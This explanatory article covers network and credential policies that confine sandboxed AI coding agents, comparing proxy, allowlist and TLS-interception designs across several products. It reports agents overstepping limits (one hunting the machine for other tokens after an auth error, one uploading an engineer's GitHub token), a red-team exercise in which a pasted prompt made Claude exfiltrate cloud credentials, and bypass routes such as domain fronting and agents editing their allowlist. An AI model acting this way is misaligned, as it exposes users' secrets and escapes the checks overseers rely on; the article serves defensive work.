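# Declared network and credential policies for sandboxed AI agents

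## What are declared network and credential policies, and what are they meant to prevent?

A declared network and credential policy is a machine-readable statement of which internet destinations an AI agent may contact and which secrets it may use there. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command shell, a browser or calls to other services. Companies that build or run agents write these policies to limit the damage an agent can do, whatever the cause. The policy is only text, usually a settings file, so a separate mechanism must enforce it. Most often this is a program that sits between the agent and the internet and refuses any connection the policy doesn't allow.

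The problem is older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper, Saltzer and Schroeder defined "confinement" as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. An agent is a borrowed program that is harder to confine than ordinary software because it works out its actions as it runs instead of following paths its programmers laid down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its deployment guide that the files and web pages an agent reads can influence what it does next.

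### A coding agent at work

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent edits a file, runs the tests and finds that one of them needs a library the machine lacks. It downloads the library from a public package registry, reruns the tests and sends the corrected code to GitHub, a code hosting service. The download and the upload both need the network. The upload also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a service that the sender is allowed to make the request. The set of operations a credential permits is its scope. A narrow token may allow changes to only one project, while a developer's own login usually permits everything the developer can do.

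By default, a coding agent runs command-line tools with the same permissions as the developer using it, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The developer's machine often holds cloud keys and private source code unrelated to the agent's task.

A sandbox narrows this access by limiting which files, processes and networks the code inside it can use. Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. In the usual design, it can leave only through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that receives each outgoing request and forwards or refuses it. The proxy works from an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and refuses all others. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why this is preferable to listing forbidden destinations. A mistake in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon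 notices, whereas normal use may never reveal that a list of forbidden destinations is letting something through by mistake. The proxy can also hold the credential and add it to outgoing requests, so the secret never enters the sandbox.

An agent does not always need an internet connection. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a setup phase installs packages with full internet access, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows access, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Secrets are also available only during setup. But the agent may discover partway through a task that a library is missing, and for such cases OpenAI offers a preset allowlist of 71 domains commonly needed to download and build software. GitHub enables a similar list by default for its Copilot agent.

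### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups the risks of an agent by where the harm starts. User misuse includes both malice and carelessness, such as asking the agent to bypass a check the user finds annoying. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody requested. Outside attackers work through the tools, files and networks the agent touches, and also attack the software around it in conventional ways. Their characteristic method against agents is prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act for someone other than its user. For example, a bug report can contain a line that asks the agent to send part of the code to a stranger's server.

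An AI agent can misbehave without any hostile aim. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log involving Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one, an agent met an authentication error and, instead of asking for help, searched the machine for other tokens it might use. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness. It does not expect better models to remove the problem, because they make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

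Addressing the causes of the three sources requires different remedies: training or discipline for users, better alignment for models, and filters for hostile text. A boundary limits the harm in the same way for all three. Data that an agent steals, leaks or sends by mistake has to leave through the same proxy, which refuses any unlisted host. Likewise, a token that is absent from the sandbox cannot leak from it.

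This argument covers only harm that has to cross the boundary. An agent can still ruin files in its own workspace or misuse a service that the allowlist permits. The argument applies to misuse by the user only if the user also cannot change the boundary, because a developer who can edit the allowlist can add any destination it leaves out.

### Told, declared, enforced, reachable

People describe an agent's access in four ways that are easy to confuse. The coding agent from above shows the difference.

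| | What it is | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Told | Text in the agent's prompt | "Use the network only to install packages and upload your changes" |
| Declared | The written policy | A settings file with two entries, the package registry and GitHub |
| Enforced | What a proxy, firewall or operating system refuses | Shell commands can connect to those two hosts and no others |
| Reachable | Everything the agent can in fact connect to, its effective reach | The two hosts, plus any site that a browsing tool outside the sandbox can open |

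A prompt affects what a model tends to do, but it doesn't block network connections. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access in cybersecurity evaluations whose machines were online. Anthropic later counted four incidents caused by this mismatch.

A declared policy, such as a list of domains, can also go unenforced without the user noticing. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, the sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands is off by default. If the user turns it on but a missing component keeps it from starting, commands run without it. The control therefore fails open, meaning that it lets traffic through when it breaks. Claude Code has a setting that makes it fail closed instead, so that the program exits if the sandbox cannot start.

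Even a sandbox that works as intended may not cover everything the agent can do. Claude Code's domain list applies to shell commands and the processes they start, but not to the agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules. It also doesn't apply to local MCP servers, which are helper programs that connect an agent to other tools and data and run with the user's full access. The Copilot agent's firewall similarly covers processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, but not MCP servers or setup steps. Anthropic recommends closing the gap by running the whole agent program, including its helpers, inside a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox. An agent can also have less access than the policy declares, because many database clients ignore the proxy and so fail to connect even to a listed host.

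*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a survey by Michael and Roesner that makes part of this distinction, separating how users specify what they want, how a system turns that into policy, and how it enforces the policy. A reviewer judging whether an agent is isolated also has to check its effective reach, because inspecting only the enforced rule would miss the web-fetching tool above.

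### Why approval by a person is not enough

The older safeguard is to ask the user for permission. When Claude Code launched, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's consent before writing, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these permission prompts, and within weeks Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which users paid less attention to each prompt as they answered more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a higher approval rate of 97%.

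Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The same post reports an experiment that gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding study, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with that of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real developers, who may therefore refuse more often, but this is less likely to explain the decline within a session. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests, which suggests that they do exercise judgement when a decision calls for it.

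Anthropic has an automated reviewer to promote as a replacement for the prompts, but research from elsewhere suggests the same problem. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to support a decision. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

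Approving actions one at a time also has a limit that closer attention can't remove, because each decision covers only one action. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path after a refusal. Users often want this, but a user who objected to the action's purpose has to recognise the same purpose in a new command.

A sandboxed agent works without interruption inside the boundary and asks for permission only when it tries to go beyond it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure measures interruptions rather than harm avoided, so it supports using a sandbox only if the boundary is sound. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise cautions that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

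Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated reviewer, a classifier that checks each action before it runs. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but let 116 through. Anthropic classifies it as a check on individual actions rather than an isolation boundary.

### The February 2026 exercise

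In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, an employee and Claude both accepted a harmful instruction. A researcher on the attacking side emailed the employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like ordinary collaboration and the prompt read like routine setup work, but one step asked Claude to read the employee's credentials for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside address. Sending data out of an environment without authorisation is called exfiltration. The employee ran the prompt. Claude completed the exfiltration in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

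Defences inside the model failed because they check whether the agent's next action departs from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. A permission prompt would have gone to the same user, whom the researcher had just deceived. Anthropic believes that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, and that the only reliable defence is in the environment, through egress controls that block the outgoing request whatever the intent and file limits that keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

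The 24-in-25 result comes from one prompt, so it is not a success rate for attacks in general. "Only" may also be a little strong by now because, according to Anthropic's August post, the classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks. But an earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, and an attacker can try more than once. A proxy that refuses every unlisted address has no comparable miss rate for a plain request to a stranger's server, as long as the proxy is running and the request has to pass through it.

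### Why network limits and file limits need each other

Either limit would have stopped the theft in the February exercise, but neither is enough alone as a general design. Without a network limit, an agent under an attacker's control can send out any file it can read. Without a file limit, a sandboxed command could undermine the network limit by changing files that other programs load later, including the agent's own settings, to widen its access on the next run. Anthropic therefore blocks writes to such files even in folders where the agent may otherwise write. NVIDIA's controls are nearly the same, and it calls three of them mandatory: limits on outbound network traffic, on writes outside the workspace and on writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are.

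Limits on reading files are looser. NVIDIA recommends them but doesn't make them mandatory, and Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including credential files. The sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so the user has to name them. Under those defaults, the file central to the February exercise would have stayed readable, and only the network limit would have protected it.

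Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege can be used to decide how far to open either limit: every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage that an accident or error can cause. By that standard, OpenAI's preset list of 71 domains is convenient but not strict. A Python project has little use for the package hosts of Haskell, Ruby and Swift, and each extra domain is one more place an agent could send data.

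## What does such a policy contain, and who can change it?

The bug-fixing agent needs three destinations: GitHub for the code, the npm registry for JavaScript packages, and Anthropic's API, through which the agent's program consults the model. Its policy takes about ten lines:

```yaml
default: deny
allow:
  - host: github.com            # code host
    port: 443
    credential: project-token
  - host: registry.npmjs.org    # package registry
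    port: 443
    methods: [GET]
  - host: api.anthropic.com     # model API
    port: 443
    credential: model-key
```

No product uses exactly this notation, but every field has a counterpart in a real format. Port 443 is the standard port for encrypted web traffic, and GET is the web's method for fetching something without changing it. The two credentials are listed only by name, and the proxy adds the matching secret to requests for the host in the same entry.

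This policy lists the model API because it is written for a sandbox that contains the whole agent. Claude Code's shell sandbox leaves the agent's own program outside, so a policy for that sandbox would need to list only GitHub and the registry.

### The default action

The default action decides what happens to a host that no entry mentions, and products with similar-looking lists can have very different defaults. GitLab, a code hosting company, runs agents on its build machines and restricts them through a project file called `agent-config.yml`. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, an agent in the sandbox can reach only a few fixed destinations until somebody adds more. Cloudflare, which rents containers to companies that run agents, allows access by default. According to its *Handle outbound traffic*, a container can reach the whole internet until the developer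 turns general access off or supplies an `allowedHosts` list, which makes refusal the default.

When a command tries to reach an unlisted host, Claude Code normally pauses it and asks the user. A setting called `strictAllowlist` makes Claude Code refuse the connection instead. According to Anthropic, the mode that skips permission prompts lets unlisted hosts through unless this setting or an equivalent lock by the organisation is on. Depending on the configuration, the same list of domains can therefore block all other hosts, require the user's approval for them, or not restrict them at all.

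A missing field can also mean something different from an empty one. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as part of a project's automation, a missing `network` field allows a default group of infrastructure domains, while an empty one allows nothing, according to GitHub's *Network Permissions*. The default can depend on the account's age, too. Docker's cloud sandboxes for agents deny everything by default, but accounts that predate this default still allow everything.

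### Domains, wildcards and ports

Most formats list both allowed and denied domains. A denied entry is useful mainly as an exception to a broader permission. In Claude Code, for example, a denied domain stays blocked even when a wildcard on the allowed list covers it, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes. Cloudflare also checks denied hosts first, and GitHub subtracts blocked domains from the allowed list.

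Treasure AI Studio, another agent platform, instead checks entries from top to bottom and applies the first that matches. If a policy allows all of GitHub's subdomains and then blocks `gist.github.com`, where anyone with an account can publish text, the block never takes effect. Moving the block to the top fixes the policy. The order wouldn't matter in the other products, which apply deny entries first.

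The same domain entry can match different hosts depending on the policy format. An entry for `example.com` covers all its subdomains in GitHub's format but only that exact host in Docker's. `*.example.com` matches the root domain and subdomains at any depth in GitHub's format, but only one level of subdomain in Docker's. Cloudflare's asterisk stands for any run of characters, so a pattern that omits the dot, such as `*example.com`, also matches unrelated domains whose names end in those letters. GitLab rejects a bare asterisk, which would otherwise match everything.

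Copying a list from one product to another can therefore change what it matches, even if the text stays the same. The mistake is hardest to notice when a deny entry now matches too little.

A policy's author can narrow an entry further by specifying a port. A Claude Code entry without a port opens every port on the host. When general internet access is off, Cloudflare allows only the two standard web ports and domain name lookups through its own servers. NVIDIA has a stricter policy format, which requires a port for each destination and a list of the programs that may connect to it. With such a policy, npm could contact the registry while another program in the same sandbox could not.

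### Methods, paths and credentials

A domain entry permits everything a host offers. To allow only part of it, a policy has to describe individual requests. According to Docker's *Organization network access policies*, an organisation's rules can specify the method, path and query parameters, and a "read-only" option covers GET and two other methods that make no changes. GitHub Agentic Workflows can restrict the part of the address after the domain name, for example to a project's issues. The proxy can enforce such rules only if it can inspect the contents of encrypted traffic.

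Cloudflare handles this with an outbound handler, a small program that a developer writes to run outside the container. It receives each request and forwards, changes or refuses it. One of Cloudflare's examples refuses every method except GET. A handler can express almost any rule, but a reviewer has to read a program instead of a list. Method limits also need testing against the tools the agent uses. Git sends POST requests even to download code over the web, so a GET-only rule for `github.com` would break the bug-fixing agent's first step.

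A policy links each credential to the destinations where the proxy may send it. In Cloudflare's version, a developer writes a handler for `github.com` that adds a token to each request for that host. Claude Code shows the sandboxed command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value for hosts listed in `injectHosts`. If the user omits that list, the proxy replaces the placeholder for every host on the allowlist. In the case of the bug-fixing agent, the proxy could then send the GitHub token to the package registry.

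Docker ties credentials to services. When a user stores a GitHub token, the proxy adds it to requests for six domains, including `gist.github.com`, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. A kit, which is an add-on package that brings an agent or tools into the sandbox, can declare more services. If the kit comes from a third party and uses the current format, the user must first approve the domains to which the proxy may send each credential. A separate file records these approvals but not the secrets. The issuing service controls a token's scope, which determines what the token can do, so two identical policies can grant very different powers.

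Some policy fields allow access that the domain list doesn't cover. Both GitLab and Claude Code can allow Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. A sandboxed command can use some sockets to direct a more powerful program outside the sandbox, and Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively grants access to the host system. Commands on Claude Code's `excludedCommands` list run outside the sandbox with the user's full access and no network proxy. A policy with a short domain list can therefore still allow broad access if it excludes a widely useful command from the sandbox.

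### The three main formats compared

| | GitLab's `agent-config.yml` | Cloudflare's containers | Claude Code's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | YAML file in the project | Program code outside the container | JSON settings at several levels |
| Unlisted host | Refuses it | Allows it until the developer restricts access | Normally asks the user |
| Lists | `allowed_domains`, `denied_domains` | `allowedHosts`, `deniedHosts` | `allowedDomains`, `deniedDomains` |
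| Ports | No separate field | Web ports and name lookups when general access is off | Optional, all ports if omitted |
| Methods | No field | Whatever a handler checks | No field |
| Credentials | No field | A handler adds them for a host | Placeholders, with `injectHosts` |

Only Cloudflare's format could express the whole ten-line policy, and it would need a handler for each of the three hosts. GitLab's file could list the three domain names, but not the GET limit or the links to credentials. GitLab restricts which environment variables the agent's sandbox receives, but a project can't change that restriction through the `network_policy` field.

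Presets make a policy shorter but harder to read. In GitLab's file, the line `include_recommended_allowed: true` adds about 170 entries, including `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage that any Amazon customer can rent. GitLab warns that such destinations could be used to exfiltrate data and leaves the option off by default. GitHub's format uses group names such as `node` and `python` for a programming language's package hosts. A reader has to look up which hosts each name covers, and the vendor can change the group while the project's file stays the same.

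### How the layers combine

The project's file is rarely the whole policy. An organisation may set a baseline, the platform may add destinations it needs for itself, and a user may approve more during the run. Each layer can be written as a set of hosts:

- F: hosts the platform always allows
- O: the organisation's allowlist
- P: the project's allowlist
- U: hosts the user approves during the run
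- D: denied hosts, from any layer

On a platform that merges the lists and lets a denial override everything except its own fixed hosts, the effective allowlist is:

E = F ∪ ((O ∪ P ∪ U) ∖ D)

Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs on such a platform, which matches host names exactly. The project's list is the ten-line policy, and the other hosts are invented for the example:

- F = {control.example.com}
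- O = {github.com, api.anthropic.com, docs.example.com}
- P = {github.com, registry.npmjs.org, api.anthropic.com}
- U = {nodejs.org, gist.github.com}
- D = {gist.github.com}

The result is E = {control.example.com, github.com, api.anthropic.com, docs.example.com, registry.npmjs.org, nodejs.org}. The agent may contact six hosts, although its project file lists three. `gist.github.com` is excluded because the organisation denies it, regardless of what the user approved. A stricter platform would ignore project and user allowlists, so that E = F ∪ (O ∖ D). The four remaining hosts would not include the package registry, so the agent couldn't install its missing library until the organisation added the registry to the baseline.

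GitLab offers both arrangements, and the administrator or the owner of the top-level group chooses between them with a checkbox. In flexible mode, GitLab merges a project's allowed domains with the organisation's, and the project may turn on the recommended domains. In strict mode, GitLab ignores the project's allowed domains but still adds its denied ones, and the project may turn the recommended domains off but not on.

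GitLab's set F has four members that no project can remove:

- `localhost`, the machine on which the agent runs
- `host.docker.internal`, the name by which a container reaches the computer that hosts it
- the customer's GitLab domain
- the service that coordinates GitLab's agents

The project's file doesn't have to list the hosts that GitLab always allows. An example job log in GitLab's documentation shows them in the settings that GitLab passes to the sandbox, in five entries, one of which covers all subdomains of `gitlab.com`. GitHub says its Copilot agent's firewall also always allows certain hosts.

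Claude Code combines single values and lists differently. For a single value, such as whether the sandbox is on, it uses the setting from the highest-priority source. According to Anthropic, the order is the organisation's managed settings, the command line, the developer's local settings for the project, the project's shared settings and the developer's general settings. Claude Code merges lists from all these sources, so a developer can add domains to a short list that the organisation deploys centrally. To prevent this, the organisation has to turn on `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which makes Claude Code allow only the domains in managed settings and refuse all others without asking. `excludedCommands` has no such lock, so a developer can still run commands outside the sandbox.

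User approvals in Claude Code also become part of the policy. "Yes" allows access to a host for the rest of the session. "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a permission rule for the web-fetching tool, and the sandbox also lets shell commands reach the domains in those rules.

Docker gives approvals a different role. According to Docker's *Organization policies*, when an organisation's policy is in force, only the organisation's rules can grant access, but a denial from any source applies, including one from the developer or a kit. The organisation can also require the developer to approve each destination. If every rule has that requirement, E = (O ∩ U) ∖ D, so a user's approval can confirm a host on the organisation's list but can't add one. In the example above, the user's two approvals would grant no access because neither host is in O.

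Docker's arrangement suits an organisation that doesn't want a tired or deceived developer to widen an agent's access. That worry is realistic, given how readily Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. But a project is delayed whenever the baseline lacks something it needs.

### Policies that change during a run

An agent needs the package registry for perhaps a minute of an hour's work, so some platforms let the policy change over time. OpenAI's Codex separates an online setup phase from offline work. Cloudflare lets developers set the time of the change in their code. In an example from Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*, the program allows `github.com` and `npmjs.org`, runs the installation and then, without stopping the sandbox, switches to a handler that refuses all web requests.

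For the bug-fixing agent, the allowlist would contain all three hosts during installation and only GitHub and the model API afterwards. Code that arrives with a package can still run during installation and stays in the sandbox afterwards, but it can then no longer reach the registry. Cloudflare's handlers see only web traffic, so to restrict other kinds of connection after installation, the developer must also turn off general internet access.

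Claude Code can grant network access for a single command. When its automated reviewer is active, Claude attaches a list of the hosts a command needs, and the reviewer judges the command and the list together. If the reviewer approves, Claude Code opens those hosts for that command only and leaves the saved settings unchanged. Because the agent proposes its own access, the limits on that access depend partly on the reviewer's judgement. An organisation can block these requests by locking the allowlist, and they can never override a denied domain.

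A policy that changes in this way has no single effective allowlist. The settings file shows only the starting point, so a reader needs a log to know what was open at a given moment. Central changes may also take time to reach developers' machines, up to five minutes with Docker. If an organisation using Docker later introduces an approval requirement, a destination that a developer has already approved stays open, though adding a denial closes it.

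### Why the agent must not be able to edit its policy

If the agent can write to the project's allowlist and the platform merges the layers, P can contain any host the agent chooses. The effective allowlist is then everything outside D, and refusing unlisted hosts by default no longer protects anything. A model trying to finish a task may make such a change simply because it treats a blocked download as a configuration error.

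A change to Claude Code's settings files could take effect immediately, because the program watches those files and reloads most changes during a session. The sandbox blocks shell commands from writing to these files, even if their folder is on the list of writable folders. Only turning off all of the sandbox's file limits removes this block, and Claude Code ignores that setting when it comes from a project's files. The agent's built-in editing tool follows separate permission rules.

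Docker and Cloudflare enforce their rules outside the sandbox. According to Docker's *AI governance*, the agent cannot change them from inside, although a kit's author can supply rules with the kit. GitLab keeps its policy in a file in the same repository as the code the agent edits. GitLab's *Agent configuration file syntax* explains that GitLab reads this file only from the project's default branch, the main line of the code, even when the agent runs from another branch. If an agent edits the file on its own branch, the edit has no effect until it reaches the default branch. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* describes branch protection and merge approval as the safeguards for that branch.

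The GitLab file also lets a project choose the container image and a setup script that runs before the agent. Either can determine which copy of the sandbox program the job uses. GitLab acknowledges that its option to require the sandbox therefore can't guarantee isolation in projects that customize either one. Whoever approves changes to the file has to check the image and script settings as carefully as the domains.

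### Settings that took effect before consent

A policy file can also be hostile from the start, because developers routinely download other people's projects. When Claude Code opens an unfamiliar folder, it asks whether the user trusts it. Anthropic recounts that outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities to it between mid-2025 and January 2026, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct one, Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up, and those settings could define a command that ran automatically before the trust question appeared. In the other cases, the program also processed input from the folder before the user had decided whether to trust it.

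Anthropic fixed all three by delaying the reading and execution of project settings until the user consents. It advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

Claude Code now waits until the user trusts a folder before applying rules in the project's shared settings that permit actions. It immediately applies rules that forbid actions or require Claude Code to ask first, because a malicious project gains little from adding restrictions. Even after the user has trusted the folder, Claude Code never accepts instructions from the project's settings about where to send a real credential. Those instructions have to come from the user, the command line or the organisation.

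## How does a proxy enforce a list of allowed domains?

The bug-fixing agent lacks a library, so it runs `npm install` inside the sandbox. npm, the JavaScript package installer, has to contact `registry.npmjs.org`, which is on the allowlist. In Claude Code's sandbox, the request goes like this:

1. npm reads the proxy's address from an environment variable, `HTTPS_PROXY`, and connects to the proxy instead of the registry. The sandbox leaves it no other way out.
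2. npm sends a CONNECT request, the standard way to request a connection to another host through a proxy. It gives the destination in plain text: `registry.npmjs.org`, port 443.
3. The proxy compares the name with the denied and allowed domains.
4. The proxy looks up the registry's numeric address and checks that it doesn't lead back to the user's own machine.
5. The proxy connects to the registry and copies data in both directions. npm and the registry encrypt this data between themselves using TLS, the web's standard encryption, so the proxy can't read it.

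If a script in the package then tries to contact an unlisted host, the proxy either refuses with an error or holds the connection until someone decides whether to allow it. Claude Code includes the refused host's name in the command's result, so the model can find out why the command failed.

According to Anthropic, if the proxy refuses a connection and the command fails, Claude may retry the command outside the sandbox, where the proxy can't block it. Depending on the permission mode, the user or the automated reviewer has to approve the retry. It runs unreviewed if the mode skips permission prompts or an existing rule allows the command. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns these retries off.

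### Why a proxy variable enforces nothing

`HTTPS_PROXY` is a convention that each program may follow or ignore. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw shows that a few lines of ordinary code can open a connection without consulting it. Even harmless programs may ignore it. Anthropic points out that the `fetch` function built into Node.js, a common way to run JavaScript, ignores proxy variables by default. An agent can also change the variable, since it is a setting in the agent's own environment.

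With the variable alone, the ten-line policy would restrict npm and Git but not a program that connects directly to the internet. The AI company V7, whose production setup simedw describes, still sets the variables in its sandboxes to help programs find the proxy. For security, it relies on a network that allows connections only to the proxy.

### Closing the other routes

On Linux, Claude Code blocks the other routes with a network namespace, a separate set of network connections that the kernel gives to a group of processes. A tool called bubblewrap starts each command in a namespace with no connection to the machine's network. According to Anthropic, the command can reach the network only through a Unix socket that leads to the proxy outside. Since npm needs a network address instead of a socket, a relay program called socat passes traffic between npm and the socket. Processes that npm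 starts stay in the same namespace, so a package's install script can also reach the network only through the proxy.

On macOS, the command stays on the machine's ordinary network, and Apple's Seatbelt framework blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy variable fails with "Network is unreachable" on Linux and "Operation not permitted" on macOS. Traffic that doesn't use TCP, the protocol most web connections use, can't leave either.

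A virtual machine needs a different arrangement because it normally comes with a working internet connection. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes one developer's setup on a Mac. The agent runs in the virtual machine, and Squid, a widely used proxy program, runs on the Mac. Squid accepts only CONNECT requests to port 443 for the domains in a 12-entry text file. Firewall rules inside the virtual machine drop all other outgoing traffic, except name lookups and traffic to local container networks. The developer tested the rules by switching off the proxy variables and checking that connections failed.

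Those rules disappeared whenever the virtual machine restarted, so the developer added a service that reloads them. If reloading fails, the virtual machine keeps its network access without the rules, and the service displays a flashing warning. Cutting off the network would have been safer, but it also cut the connection the developer used to control the virtual machine.

GitHub's firewall for agents redirects web traffic to a proxy, Squid, rather than relying on programs to send it there. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent and Squid run in separate containers. Rules in the agent's container rewrite the destination of every web connection so that it goes to Squid, regardless of what the proxy variables contain. Rules on the host machine drop any traffic that doesn't go through Squid, except DNS lookups. The host rules also apply to traffic from any containers the agent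 starts.

GitHub rejected using a network namespace with no outside connection, arguing that each child process of an MCP server would need its own setup. But ordinary child processes inherit their parent's namespace, and Claude Code's sandbox depends on this. The objection is stronger for new containers, which normally get their own namespaces.

After finding proxy variables insufficient, simedw tried a Docker network with no route to the internet and lists what this left open: Docker's own name lookup service, other ports on the proxy's container, services on the host machine, and traffic using IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, which IPv4 rules don't cover. V7's final firewall lets a sandbox open connections only to the proxy's address and port. It also blocks the host's other services, and IPv6 is off.

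### What a rule can see

How finely a policy can distinguish between requests depends on how much of the traffic the enforcing program can read.

| Level | What the rule can read | What it can tell apart | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | The numeric address and the port | Two servers with different addresses | Two sites that share an address |
| Hostname only | The name of the requested host | `github.com` and `gist.github.com` | A download from `github.com` and an upload to it |
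| Full request after TLS termination | The method, path, headers and contents as well | A download and an upload, or two projects on one site | A bug fix and a disguised leak, if both are uploads to the same project |

IP address rules work well for a firewall that only allows traffic to the proxy, but they work poorly for a list of websites because one address can serve many domains and a site's addresses can change. INNOQ's developer gave up approving addresses one at a time, partly because it was unclear which domains they belonged to.

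A proxy or firewall can read the hostname without decrypting anything, from either the CONNECT request or the first message of a TLS connection. In that TLS message, the client normally names the server it wants so that the server can choose the right certificate. The hosting company Vercel checks the TLS name in its sandbox product and rejects unlisted destinations before the program sends any data. cramforce's post explaining the design notes that an HTTP proxy requires programs to cooperate and doesn't cover protocols such as those of the Redis and Postgres databases. A check on the TLS name covers any protocol that uses TLS.

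By default, Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the requested hostname but does not inspect encrypted content. It therefore can't distinguish the bug-fixing agent's upload of corrected code from an upload of the developer's private files to the same host.

The check also relies on a name that the client supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could use domain fronting, in which the visible name is an allowed one but the encrypted request is meant for a different site. This works only if a hosting provider serves both sites and allows the mismatch, so it doesn't give the code access to the whole internet. But a hostname-only allowlist is weaker than it looks when it includes hosts on large shared networks. A proxy can fix this by decrypting the traffic and checking that the two names match.

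Claude Code has an experimental setting, `tlsTerminate`, that makes its proxy decrypt traffic, but only to insert credentials, not to filter content. A user who wants content filtering can substitute their own proxy, but Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and check for local addresses then no longer apply to traffic sent to the replacement. A company that wants to keep Claude Code's allowlist can instead place its own proxy after Claude Code's, so that Claude Code checks each connection against the allowlist first and forwards only the permitted ones.

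### TLS termination with a private authority

TLS is supposed to prevent anyone between npm and the registry from reading their traffic. The registry presents a certificate for its name, and npm accepts it only if a certificate authority that npm trusts has signed it. A proxy can't normally present a valid certificate for `registry.npmjs.org`, so to decrypt the traffic, the proxy's operator creates a private certificate authority and makes the programs in the sandbox trust it.

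Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes how Cloudflare intercepts encrypted requests from its sandboxes. Cloudflare creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox and puts the authority's public certificate inside the sandbox. When npm opens a connection to its registry, a network process outside the sandbox reads the server name from the first TLS message. The process creates a certificate for that name, signs it with the sandbox's authority and completes the TLS handshake in the registry's place. The developer's outbound handler then receives the decrypted request. If the handler forwards the request, it travels to the registry over a second encrypted connection.

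Anyone with the certificate authority's private key could impersonate any website to programs that trust that authority. Cloudflare keeps the key in a process beside the container and never shares it between sandboxes, so a stolen key would endanger only one sandbox. GitHub makes TLS termination optional and limits the risk by creating a new authority for every run. The authority's certificate is valid for at most a day, and the firewall deletes the key when the run ends.

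The most immediate problem is that some programs refuse the new certificate. Programming languages and tools keep separate lists of trusted authorities, so simedw sets five environment variables to cover the common ones. A program that these variables don't cover stops with a TLS error. An agent may well turn off certificate checks, since that is the easy way around the error. This doesn't open the sandbox, but the agent may leave the change in the code it delivers, which would then accept forged certificates elsewhere.

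Some programs use certificate pinning: they accept only a particular certificate or authority for a given site. They may reject the proxy's certificate even if everything else in the sandbox trusts it. The operator then has to either do without the program or exempt the host from decryption, which prevents the proxy from enforcing rules on the contents of that traffic.

According to Cloudflare, its sandboxes decrypt web traffic by default and make a "best effort" to get common programs to trust the certificate authority. In its plain containers, decryption is off by default, and the developer has to set `interceptHttps` and install the certificate each time the container starts. Until the developer does both, a handler that refuses every method except GET has no effect on encrypted requests, which make up most web traffic.

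A proxy that terminates TLS can also read everything that passes through it, including passwords, private source code and the agent's conversation with the model, which makes its memory and logs a target for attackers. An operator can limit this risk by decrypting only some connections. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, decrypts only traffic to Anthropic's own API and leaves connections to GitHub and the package registries encrypted, according to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*.

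The proxy is also one more component that can fail. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, but an allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. That proxy checked destinations as designed, so the failure is better evidence of the limits of destination checks than of the risks of decryption. It still supports Anthropic's advice to be wary of custom components. By default, GitHub uses Squid to read only hostnames, partly to keep encryption intact between the agent and the website.

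### Why name lookups need their own rule

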